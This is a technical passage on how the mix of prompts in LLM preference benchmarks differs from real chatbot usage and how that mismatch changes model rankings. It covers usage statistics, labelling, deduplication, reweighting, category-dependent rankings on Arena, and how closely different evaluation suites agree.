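It is harder to tell which use a claim about a training method covers, because researchers often report only that the method improves a model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took conversations in which users had complained about a response, used GPT-4o-mini to write new responses that addressed the complaints, and trained small models on the results. As a control, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's responses to randomly chosen conversations. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-7B scored higher than the control on MT-Bench (6.68 against 6.37 out of 10) but lower on WildBench (24.5 against 28.9 on that suite's scale). GPT-4 judged both with the same instructions, so the difference probably comes from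 the prompts. The results support the claim that the method improves answers to short questions written by researchers, but not that it improves answers to real users' long requests.

### What people ask chatbots for

The best public evidence on chatbot users in general comes from OpenAI. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. The mix changed a good deal within a year:

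| Topic | July 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help: programming, calculations and data analysis | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia, such as creating an image | 2% | 7% |

The rest were small talk, personal matters, role play and messages that did not fit any category. Programming alone made up 4.2% of messages over the whole period. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help may have declined because programmers moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT.

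Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total. Among work messages, 40% were about writing and just over 10% were requests for technical help, so a claim about office workers needs a different mix of prompts from a claim about all users.

The study leaves out some groups that matter for certain claims. It covers only personal accounts, not business, enterprise or education plans, and excludes people who were not logged in, gave their age as under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People with confidential work are probably more likely than others to opt out. Chatterji and colleagues also took only one message per conversation, so a conversation spent editing a report all afternoon counts the same as one with a single question about the weather.

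Anthropic (2026) published newer figures for its model Claude in June. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product often used for longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. About a sixth produced code or other technical work.

The mix also depended on the date. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anyone sampling their own records should cover whole weeks, and ideally different parts of the year.

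The share of coding on Claude depends on how one counts it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that coding was the top use in Anthropic's data for February 2026, at 35%, about twice the share of code in the June report. Usage may have shifted, but the June figure is based on what Claude produced. A question about why a program crashes probably falls under coding in the February data and under explanations in the June report.

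Coding is also more common on Claude than on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference in users. That fits the pattern Anthropic (2026) described, in which early adopters favour specific uses such as coding and later users bring a much wider range of tasks. A claim about chatbot users in general should therefore rely more on the ChatGPT figures, since ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025.

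### Labelling the prompts

An audit needs six labels for each prompt: topic, task, length, number of turns, language and difficulty. The topic is what the request is about, and the task is what the user wants done. "Translate this tenancy agreement" and "Can my landlord evict me?" share a topic but are different tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. A script can measure length, count turns and detect the language, but a person or a language model has to assign the other labels.

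*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) offers one useful model for this work, which starts from a fixed list of categories. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks containing 839,000 items in ten languages. BenchHub labels each item by subject (six broad subjects and 64 narrow ones), by skill (knowledge, reasoning or value judgement) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. It labels task, answer format and tool use only once per benchmark. That works for a set of school mathematics problems, but a set of mixed chatbot requests needs a task label for every prompt.

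Jung and colleagues instead built categories from the 135,634 Arena votes themselves:

1. GPT-5 mini wrote a short English description of each prompt's topic, so that requests with the same aim but different wording would end up together.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 400 groups by their embeddings. More groups would have been more specific but would have left fewer votes in each for comparing models.
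3. GPT-5.2 proposed broader categories for the groups.
4. The researchers corrected the proposal, moving 13% of the groups and adding a tenth of the broader categories by hand.

The result has eight top-level and 53 mid-level categories. A fixed list of categories makes it easier to compare prompt sets, but categories built from the data can reveal kinds of prompts that nobody would have listed in advance, such as questions about how many r's there are in "strawberry".

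For a claim about chatbot users in general, the simplest choice is the classifier from the usage study. Chatterji and colleagues published its instructions for sorting messages into 24 categories. Running them on a test set gives category shares that can be compared directly with ChatGPT's. The classifier also reads up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing alone. An auditor labelling conversations with several turns should also include earlier messages.

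Difficulty is the least reliable label. Model ratings of difficulty can help find trivial prompts, but the prompts rated difficult may not be the ones the tested models do badly on. GPT-4o-mini rated the complexity of MT-Bench 3.85 out of 5 and that of WildBench 4.31, a modest gap even though the two suites differ greatly in length.

These labels also don't show why people asked. Liu and colleagues scored random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat on the seven qualities used to build Arena-Hard. Prompts from both sources had about 2.2 of the seven on average, even though people came to one site to test models and to the other mainly for everyday tasks. To learn why people asked, an auditor has to look at how the prompts were collected.

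### Checking the labels

BenchHub's labels come from a small language model, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained to assign them. On 307 items that already had labels, it got the subject right 87% of the time, the skill 97% and the cultural focus 99%. The subject test was lenient because an item could have several subject labels and counted as correct if the right one was among them.

BenchHub also reports a stricter check, in which a person marked wrong and missing labels on more than 200 items that had at least two subject labels. The F1 score, which falls with either kind of error and is 1 for perfect labels, was 0.84 for broad subjects and 0.75 for narrow ones. Broad subjects are therefore safer for comparing shares, unless the claim depends on a narrow one.

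Accuracy also varies by language. A multilingual version of the labeller assigned the correct narrow subject to 80% of Dutch questions but only 61% of Swahili ones. Checking the labels on English prompts therefore does not guarantee that they are accurate for the other languages in a multilingual set.

Random errors make two prompt sets look more alike than they are. If a labeller assigns one label in ten at random, all differences between the sets' shares shrink by a tenth. In BenchHub, errors added on purpose had this flattening effect, although the largest subject in each of seven benchmarks remained the largest even with 30% of labels disturbed. Systematic errors are more troublesome. If a labeller files half of all requests for advice under "information", the shares will be wrong however many prompts it labels.

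Jung and colleagues repeated their procedure with different numbers of groups, each time sorting prompts by whether the model ranking in their category was close to the overall ranking or far from it. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts (a kappa of 0.71). This is evidence that the procedure is stable, but it could still make the same mistake in every run. Chatterji and colleagues did compare their classifiers with human judgement, but they used WildChat conversations because nobody on the team was allowed to read ChatGPT messages. The error rate on ChatGPT itself could therefore be somewhat different.

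For a set of 500 prompts, one person can label a random 200 without seeing the model's labels. If the model is right 85% of the time, this sample will measure its accuracy to within about five percentage points. A similar sample from the intended use is also worth labelling, because a model that labels tidy test prompts well may do worse on real messages.

### Finding duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. To find close variants, researchers usually compare embeddings and inspect pairs above a similarity threshold. BenchHub reports 285 pairs of English items from different benchmarks with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, nearly all with identical text. About 100 were math word problems that appear in both GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and ToolQA, a test of tool use. Anyone who combined the two benchmarks without checking for duplicates would count those problems twice.

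Whether to delete duplicate prompts depends on who sent them. If hundreds of customers ask a bank how to reset a password, the repetition is part of the intended use, and deleting it would give rare questions too much weight. Copies from one user or script can make a question seem more common than it is, so there is more reason to delete them. If the set has no user identifiers, the auditor may be unable to tell these cases apart, but can calculate the results with and without the duplicates.

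Some methods remove duplicates by spreading the sample evenly over a map of the embeddings, an option BenchHub offers. In a test with 60 artificial duplicates among some 7,700 mathematics items, its samples contained at most one duplicate each, while large random samples often contained more than five. However, spreading the sample evenly also underrepresents popular topics, so it changes the topic shares that the audit is meant to measure.

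### What the common prompt sets contain

Coding illustrates how much the mix differs:

| Source | Share of coding | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | 4% | Programming messages |
| AlpacaEval | 6% | Coding tasks |
| MT-Bench | 12.5% | One of eight equal categories |
| Claude chat and Cowork, 2026 | About 17% | Conversations that produced code or technical work |
| Arena votes, 2025 | About 30% | Prompts about software and AI |
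| Arena-Hard | Over 57% | Coding and debugging tasks |

The differences in definition are too small to explain a range from 4% to 57%. Arena-Hard is a reasonable match for a team choosing a programming assistant, but a poor one for a claim about the public. Jung and colleagues attribute the 30% in the Arena votes to an over-representation of software developers and people who work on AI.

AlpacaEval's share of coding tasks is about right for the public, but its other categories are harder to assess. Lin and colleagues classified more than half of its tasks as information seeking, compared with only 24% of messages in the ChatGPT study. Another 29% of the ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, and Lin and colleagues may have counted many such requests as information seeking. If they did, AlpacaEval is close to the public's mix. If they didn't, its share of factual questions is twice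 the public's. We can only tell by running the same classifier on both.

The Arena votes also include over 1,000 prompts that are just greetings, and 205 versions of the question about the r's in "strawberry". Voters chose a winner in 79% of the greeting cases, although the responses often hardly differed. Jung and colleagues warn that such prompts can distort rankings, but their direct effect must be small, because a thousand greetings are about 0.7% of the votes. Even a model that won all of them would gain less than a percentage point in win rate over a model that lost them all. The greetings could matter more in a small set drawn from the same data, or for a model that happened to be compared with others mostly on greetings.

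Benchmark names are a poor guide to content. BenchHub compared the labels of each English benchmark's items with the benchmark's stated subjects and found that 65% of items fell outside those subjects. For example, ToolBench, a test of tool use, contains questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. The 65% figure probably depends heavily on a few benchmarks, since ToolBench and BBQ, a test for social bias, supply more than half of the English items. Still, someone who needs prompts on a neglected subject may find them in sets with unrelated names.

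Prompt sets that serve the same purpose can also differ in subject. By BenchHub's labels, the humanities and social sciences make up a quarter of Arena's prompts and more than half of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam often used to summarise a model's general ability. KMMLU, a Korean exam in the same style, is 76% science and technology. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU may therefore be weaker in Korean, weaker in science, or both.

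Prompts vary as much in length as in subject. The average request has 202 characters in MT-Bench, slightly more than in AlpacaEval but only about a fifth as many as in WildBench. Including earlier turns of the conversation, WildBench tasks average about 3,400 characters, 20 times as many as AlpacaEval tasks. Published lengths are not always comparable. Liu and colleagues report 92 tokens for MT-Bench and 499 for WildBench, about twice what one would expect from the character counts, perhaps because they included more of each conversation. An auditor should measure the test set and the intended use with the same script, and compare the share of very long requests as well as the average length.

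### How much a mismatch can change the win rate

With category shares for both the prompt set (p_k) and the intended use (q_k), a single number can express how far apart they are:

D = ½ × sum of |p_k − q_k|

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is the share of prompts that would have to move to another category for the two mixes to match. In an invented example, a company plans an assistant for its office staff and tests model A against model B on a set with many coding prompts:

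| Category | Prompt set | Intended use | Difference | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 57% | 10% | 47 | 60% |
| Writing | 10% | 30% | 20 | 42% |
| Information | 10% | 35% | 25 | 45% |
| Other | 23% | 25% | 2 | 50% |

The differences add up to 94 points, and D is half of that, 47%. A wins 54.4% on the prompt set but would win only 46.9% with the staff's mix of requests. The test therefore overstates A's win rate by 7.5 points and ranks the wrong model first.

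D also limits how large this error can be. In the worst case, all the surplus prompts belong to the category where A does best, and all the missing ones to the category where A does worst. The error in the win rate is therefore at most

D × (highest w_k − lowest w_k)

where w_k is again A's win rate in category k. Here the limit is 47% of 18 points, or 8.5 points, slightly more than the actual error.

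The limit is most useful when a published result gives only the overall win rate. Suppose a reader knows that A wins 54.4% of the time and thinks it unlikely that A wins less than 40% or more than 60% in any category. If D is 47%, the error could be as large as 9.4 points, so A might well lose in the intended use. If D is 10%, the error could be at most 2 points, and A would still be ahead, ignoring sampling error.

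D is at least as large as the difference in any one category, so the difference in coding alone means that D between Arena-Hard and ChatGPT's personal users is at least 50%.

The choice of categories affects D. If the company merged coding with writing, and information with everything else, D would fall to 27% without any change in the prompts. Very narrow categories raise D, even when the sample is random. A random sample of 500 requests sorted into 400 equally common topics would have a D of about 36%, because many topics would get no prompts or too many by chance. With the four categories in the example, chance would produce a D of only about 3%. Categories should be narrow enough to separate tasks on which the models differ, but each should contain a few dozen prompts.

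### Reweighting and its cost

If the set contains some prompts from every category, the company can correct the mix without collecting more prompts by weighting each one by q_k / p_k. A coding prompt then has a weight of 0.18, a writing prompt 3 and an information prompt 3.5, which brings A's win rate to the 46.9% calculated above.

The cost is precision. A set of 500 prompts with these shares has only 50 on writing and 50 on information, yet together they now determine 65% of the result. The effective sample size, the number of correctly mixed prompts that would give an equally precise answer, is roughly

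n_eff = n / sum of (q_k² / p_k) = 500 / 2.41 = 207

The margin of error grows from about 4.4 to 6.8 points, so A's corrected win rate lies between roughly 40% and 54%. The company can no longer tell which model its staff would prefer.

The company can restore the precision by adding prompts of the kinds that are underrepresented in its set. Adding 100 writing and 125 information prompts would raise the effective sample size to about 530, whereas adding 225 more coding prompts would barely change it.

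Reweighting cannot help if a category has no prompts. About 7% of ChatGPT messages concern images and other media, and a text-only set has none of these. If A wins half of the other requests, its overall win rate could be from 46.5% to 53.5%, depending on how many of the missing ones it wins. The company can collect such prompts or limit its conclusion to text requests.

Reweighting also doesn't change the prompts within a category. About two thirds of writing requests on ChatGPT are to edit, translate or otherwise work on text that the user supplies. A writing category made up of requests for new blog posts does not represent these requests, and tripling its weight increases the effect of the mismatch on the overall result. The same problem arises if the information prompts are much harder than those of the intended users. The company should read a few dozen prompts from a category before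 assigning it a weight.

Jung and colleagues built a website for this kind of work on the Arena data, where users choose categories, read example prompts, set weights and watch the ranking change. This is useful for exploring, but it also lets people try weights until their favourite model comes first. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* warns of the same misuse with BenchHub's custom sets. A company can guard against this by deriving the weights from its usage data and writing them down before anyone sees the results.

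## Measuring how far a ranking depends on the prompts

Estimates of how far a ranking depends on the prompts vary widely. Some researchers find that rankings differ greatly between groups of prompts in a single dataset, while others find that suites with quite different prompts rank models almost identically. Chance complicates both findings, because a small group of prompts can rank models slightly differently from the full set even if the kind of prompt makes no difference.

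### Rankings by category on Arena

Jung and colleagues ranked models within each of the 53 mid-level categories they had found in the Arena votes, using win rates excluding ties, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), web front ends (0.70), and simple queries and quick facts (0.76).

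Chance explains some of this variation. Excluding ties leaves about 98,000 votes, so each of the 53 models has about 70 contests in an average category. This gives each win rate a standard error of 6 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a category ranking would have a correlation of only about 0.86 with the overall ranking (10 / √(10² + 6²)), even if the prompts made no difference. By the same calculation, chance alone would lower the correlation to 0.60 only if each model had about 14 contests in the category. The figure for data processing is therefore probably too low to be due to chance alone, unless the category is very small.

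The highest correlations may be inflated because Jung and colleagues smoothed the win rates to allow for small samples. If the smoothing pulls a model's win rate in each category towards its overall win rate, the rankings in small categories will look more like the overall ranking than they really are.

In data processing, three of the eight Claude models ranked in the top five, although none was in the top 20 overall. If the ranks in this category were random, at least three Claude models would land in the top five about 2% of the time. A 2% coincidence would not be remarkable by itself, because Jung and colleagues singled out this category as the most unusual of 53. But the category's ranks had a correlation of 0.60 with the overall ranking, which makes such a jump less likely than it would be with random ranks. A language model that compared the responses attributed Claude's wins to correctness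 and precision with structured data, but this is only a guess at the voters' reasons.

The clearest specialist is minimax-m1, which ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses (82%). Jung and colleagues compared each model's win rate in a category with its win rate everywhere else, and for minimax-m1 in mathematics the difference was more than eight standard errors. Across the 2,800 or so combinations of model and category, chance alone would produce a largest difference of a little under four standard errors. The model won 95% of its contests on algebra questions and 92% on advanced number theory, so easy arithmetic does not explain its success.

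### Rankings on resampled benchmarks

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* directly tests the effect of the prompt mix by drawing many test sets from one pool. It measures accuracy on questions from existing benchmarks rather than preference, so its results are only indirect evidence about preference rankings.

The researchers tested 15 open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on a pool of about 33,000 English questions from BenchHub. In 100 simulations, they drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, in Arena's subject proportions, and in those of MixEval, another general benchmark. A model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points on average across the four mixes, and the largest shift was 4.95 points. In Korean, the average was 4.95 points and the largest shift was 7.25. For comparison, a single set of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points.

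A harder mix can lower every model's score without changing the ranking, but here the ranks changed too. Comparing each of the 15 models' ranks across six pairs of mixes gave 90 comparisons, of which 48 showed a statistically significant difference. A hundred simulations are enough to detect even small shifts, so the result is evidence that the effect is real, but not that it is large.

Differences between single subjects were larger. Between science and art and sports, 29.5% of model pairs (31 of 105) reversed their order, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.41. The typical model's best and worst ranks across the six subjects were five places apart. General test sets mix several subjects, so their rankings should differ less.

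The mix of subjects matters most when two models have nearly equal overall accuracy. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the same pairs typically differed by 4.70 points within subjects. Leads in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the total, so a modest change in the subject weights can reverse the ranking of such a pair.

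The researchers also built question sets for particular products. Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked above Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on a set for a legal chatbot, which tests legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers, but below it on a general set. Mistral Small 3.2 entered the top three on a set for a guide to traditional Korean art. Narrow sets usually have fewer questions, so a swap between adjacent models needs a confidence interval before it can justify choosing one over the other.

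### Strengths that vary with the prompt

A ranking for a single category ignores all the votes from other categories, and it becomes awkward when a prompt belongs to several. A contextual Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes at once and lets each model's strength depend on the prompt x:

P(i beats j on x) = e^(s_i(x)) / (e^(s_i(x)) + e^(s_j(x)))

s_i(x) = a_i + b_i1 × x_1 + b_i2 × x_2 + …

Here x_1 is 1 if the prompt has the first label, for example "code", and 0 otherwise. The number a_i is model i's strength on a prompt without labels, and b_i1 is what the first label adds to it. Suppose model A has a strength of 0 and gains 0.4 on code, while model B has a strength of 0.1 and loses 0.2 on code. A leads by 0.5 on coding prompts and should win 62% of them. On the others, B leads by 0.1 and should win about 52%.

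Menendez, Liu and Dai fit this model to Arena votes in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* and attach a confidence set to each rank. For a given kind of prompt, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in strength between a model and each of its rivals, wide enough that all the intervals hold together 95% of the time. A rival is clearly better or clearly worse if its interval excludes zero. With M models, the rank then lies between

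(number of clearly better models) + 1 and M − (number of clearly worse models)

If two of the ten models are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, that model ranks between third and fifth. This range is valid for one model at a time. A claim about the whole ranking needs intervals that hold for all pairs of models together, which widens the ranges.

The data were the 2025 Arena votes for ten models, without ties, and the labels were Arena's own ten tags. These are some of the estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95% confidence sets:

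| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the sets are so wide that the exact rank means little. In mathematics, four of these five models could be anywhere from first to seventh. The full results contain 100 such sets, and about five of them would miss the true rank by chance.

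Prompts with a single tag are also unusual. A request for code normally needs problem-solving and technical accuracy too, so a rank for "code" alone is partly an extrapolation. More realistic combinations gave clearer results. On complex coding prompts with six tags, Qwen-Max ranked second (1–3) and Grok-4 ranked tenth (only 10 in its set). On creative prompts, Grok-4 ranked first (only 1 in its set) and Qwen-Max ranked ninth (4–10). Sampling error is unlikely to explain this reversal. However, the model assumes that the effects of tags add up, so that "creativity" helps Grok-4 as much in a coding request as in a request for a poem.

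Menendez, Liu and Dai also studied prompt length, using five models from an older Arena release. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7B last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five models could have had any rank. Long prompts are rare on Arena, so the votes contain little information about them, and the result doesn't show that the models handled them equally well. At roughly 850 tokens, the average length of a WildBench task with its earlier turns, the older votes could only place GPT-4-1106 in the top three.

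In 2025, Frick, Chen and colleagues introduced Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which doesn't need tags. They trained a language model on Arena votes to read a prompt and predict every model's Bradley-Terry strength on it. A company can average these predictions over its own requests to get its own ranking. The predictions can reflect distinctions that no list of tags includes, but their uncertainty is harder to estimate.

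A router can use the same predictions to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025, the team's router took first place on Arena. If one model had been best on every prompt, a router could at most have equalled it, so this result is good evidence that the best model depends on the prompt.

### Correlated prompts

If two prompts test the same weakness, a model that fails one will probably fail the other, so the second prompt adds little information. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) looks for such correlations between prompts in four benchmarks. Three have right answers. ANLI tests whether one statement follows from another, and HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA test common sense. The fourth, CNN/Daily Mail, scores summaries of news articles by their overlap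 with a reference summary.

The researchers shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which preserves its average score but breaks any link between prompts. On all four benchmarks, the real results formed more distinct groups than the shuffled ones. However, shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between prompts, so some of the grouping may only reflect that certain prompts are easy or hard for every model. This shared difficulty does not affect a comparison between two models, which is sensitive only to links between prompts that favour the same model.

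Such links make a result less precise than the number of prompts suggests. If prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same group, the effective number of prompts is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 500 prompts fall into 50 groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the prompts are equivalent to about 179 independent ones, and the margin of error on a 50% win rate grows from 4.4 to 7.3 points. Arena-Hard takes only two prompts from each topic, which limits the problem, at least for correlation within a topic. An analyst can account for the correlation in a confidence interval by resampling whole groups of prompts instead of single ones.

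The groups may be hard to find. On ANLI, Ailem and colleagues found no relationship between how similar two prompts were in meaning and how similarly models did on them. They did find a relationship between models' performance and the notes people had written about why a model got a prompt wrong, for example because it had not added up some losses. Two prompts about unrelated subjects can therefore both depend on arithmetic, which topic labels would not show. On CNN/Daily Mail, by contrast, models did similarly on articles with similar content, such as those about the economy.

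When Ailem and colleagues reweighted the prompts according to these groups, some models moved by up to five places. One method kept a single typical prompt from each group, which makes the test much shorter, so part of the movement is probably noise.

They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights on each benchmark. Scores varied by up to 10% on the three benchmarks with right answers, and on ANLI the top two models swapped places in about half the trials. On CNN/Daily Mail, there were almost no swaps.

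These random weights hardly change the mix of prompts, so the ANLI result does not show that the ranking depends strongly on that mix. If half of ANLI's 1,200 prompts belonged to one category, its share would usually stay between 47% and 53%. The random weights instead imitate sampling error, which statisticians estimate with the same procedure, known as the Bayesian bootstrap. With 1,200 right-or-wrong answers, a model's score should range over about ten points across 100,000 trials, even if the prompts are unrelated. The swaps therefore mean that the ANLI scores do not establish which of the top two models is better. Testing whether a different mix would favour one of them requires changing the weights of whole categories.

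### Two votes that changed the top model

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* asks how few votes someone would have to remove to change the model in first place. Trying every possible combination would take too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the difference in strength between two models. It then removes the most influential votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model again to confirm the swap. These are some of the results:

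| Data | Removals needed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena's web development votes | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Arena votes come from an older release in which GPT-4-0125-preview ranked just above GPT-4-1106-preview. Removing the two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview first. In those votes it had lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley-Terry fit, losing to such weak models lowers a strong model's score a lot.

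The method searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The two models that swapped places were versions of the same product with nearly equal scores, so the swap wouldn't matter to a reader who treated them as tied. The result doesn't mean that two careless voters can turn a bad model into the winner.

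The paper suggests that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged carefully designed questions. The gap between the models' scores is another likely reason. MT-Bench's votes cover only six models, and the top two were GPT-4 and the first Claude. The paper's results show that models with close scores are easier to swap, so we can't tell from the table how much of the robustness comes from the quality of the votes and how much from the size of the gap. Even basketball results, which involve no careless voters, were sensitive to a few removals.

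### How closely suites agree

Several suites with very different prompts do order models in much the same way. Lin and colleagues report that WildBench's pairwise scores have a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ratings on hard English prompts, and its single-response scores one of 0.95. These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves and not just their order, and they cover only the six strongest models. The paper also gives figures for all 14 models that had results on every suite:

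| Suite | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Kendall's τ, all 14 | Pairs ordered differently from Arena, of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, pairwise | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.912 | 4 |
| WildBench, single scores | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.890 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.868 | 6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.818 | About 8 |

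AlpacaEval contains many information requests and Arena-Hard many coding tasks, but each suite ranked only a few of the 91 model pairs differently from Arena. The choice between these suites hardly matters for roughly ordering models that differ widely.

The suites' agreement with Arena also depends on which models are compared. By Pearson correlation, AlpacaEval matched Arena better than Arena-Hard did across all 14 models, but worse among the top six. In their 2024 work on BenchBench, a tool for comparing benchmarks in a standard way, Perlitz and colleagues also found that two benchmarks agree less on a few closely ranked models than on a wide range.

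A wide range of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach, as in AlpacaFarm's check against its demo requests. If a suite's scores typically differ from Arena's by 3 points, the correlation is 0.98 when the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but 0.71 when the standard deviation is 3 points, although the suite is equally accurate in both cases.

Lin and colleagues considered the top six models separately because new models are likely to compete with the strongest ones, but a correlation over so few models is very uncertain. The rough 95% interval is 0.86 to 1.00 for WildBench's pairwise scores and 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard. WildBench may well match Arena better on strong models, but these figures are too uncertain to show it.

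Two evaluation suites whose rankings correlate highly can still disagree about which of two particular models is better. Llama-3-8B-SimPO, a small model with extra preference training, had a length-corrected win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.4% for Llama-3-70B, which is almost nine times its size. The larger model led by 60.4 to 53.9 on WildBench and by 41.1 to 33.8 on Arena-Hard. A developer who used only AlpacaEval would have concluded that the extra training had made the smaller model better than the larger one.

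Lin and colleagues attribute this result partly to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and partly to its instructions for the judge. On WildBench, the two models did about equally well on information-seeking and creative tasks, but the small one did worse on others. AlpacaEval's many information requests could therefore have hidden the larger model's lead, but they do not explain why the small model was ten points ahead, so the judging probably contributed.

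### Separability and agreement with confidence

MT-Bench ranked 20 models in much the same order as Arena's English ranking, but it had low separability. To account for both order and separability, Li and colleagues also calculated agreement with confidence. A pair of models scores 1 if both the suite and Arena separate it and order it the same way, −1 if both separate it but order it the opposite way, and 0 if either cannot separate it. The measure is the average of these scores.

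| Prompt set | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Separability | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 93.2% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 91.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| 250 random WildChat prompts | 45.5% | 75.6% | 36.4% |

Li and colleagues define agreement as an average over all pairs of models. A pair that the suite cannot separate counts as 0, so under this definition agreement could never exceed separability. Agreement does exceed separability for MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, so the published figures must use fewer pairs, probably only those that Arena separates.

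On that reading, MT-Bench hardly contradicts Arena. It separates 22.6% of 190 pairs, or 43. Arena separates about 163, and MT-Bench's 26.6% agreement is also 43 pairs, so nearly every pair that MT-Bench separates is in the same order on Arena. Its agreement is low because it separates so few pairs. The rank correlation is high because even uncertain scores tend to put a much better model ahead.

Unlike MT-Bench, the random WildChat prompts separated three quarters of model pairs, but their agreement with Arena was only 36.4%. Agreement can be that low if a set orders roughly a quarter of the pairs it separates oppositely to Arena. MT-Bench needs more prompts to be useful for close comparisons, whereas adding more random WildChat prompts would only make their disagreement with Arena more certain.

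The Brier score, another measure in the same paper, penalises confident mistakes. For each pair of models, it takes the suite's estimated probability that one is worse than the other, compares it with Arena's order, and squares the error. A suite that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25, and a perfect one would score 0. Arena-Hard scored 0.069, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench separated far fewer pairs than AlpacaEval but scored slightly better because it made confident mistakes less often.

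Separability is a strict test because two 95% confidence intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. The models also respond to the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt is usually more precise than comparing their separate intervals. A better analysis could probably distinguish more than 43 pairs of models on MT-Bench, though 80 questions would still be too few to distinguish models that are nearly equal.

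When two suites separate a pair of models in opposite directions, the cause may be the judge rather than the prompts. With Arena-Hard's prompts unchanged, the rank correlation with Arena was 95.2% when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the responses, 93.2% with GPT-4-Turbo, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama-3-70B. Changing the judge therefore made more difference than replacing Arena-Hard with AlpacaEval or MT-Bench. To measure the effect of the prompts, an analyst should compare the models on both prompt sets using the same judge, instructions and scoring rule. If the two sets still separate the pair in opposite directions, comparing win rates by category can show whether the mix of prompts is responsible.

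## Choosing several suites and combining their results

A preference result that holds on several suites is less likely to be due to the peculiarities of one prompt set. However, three suites with similar prompts provide little more evidence than one, and an average across suites can hide that different models do best on different suites.

### Choosing the suites

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

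1. List the kinds of request in the intended use.
2. Choose suites that together cover those requests and whose prompts have different origins, such as researchers, real conversations and recruited participants.
3. Drop suites that are too small or too easy to separate the models in question.
4. Work out what the judging will cost for every version of every model that needs testing.
5. Set at least one suite aside until development ends.
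6. Write down the suites and the method of combining them before anyone sees the results.

No single suite has to cover the whole intended use, but averaging results will not make up for a kind of request that every suite lacks. A small suite also adds little to a close comparison, because with 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

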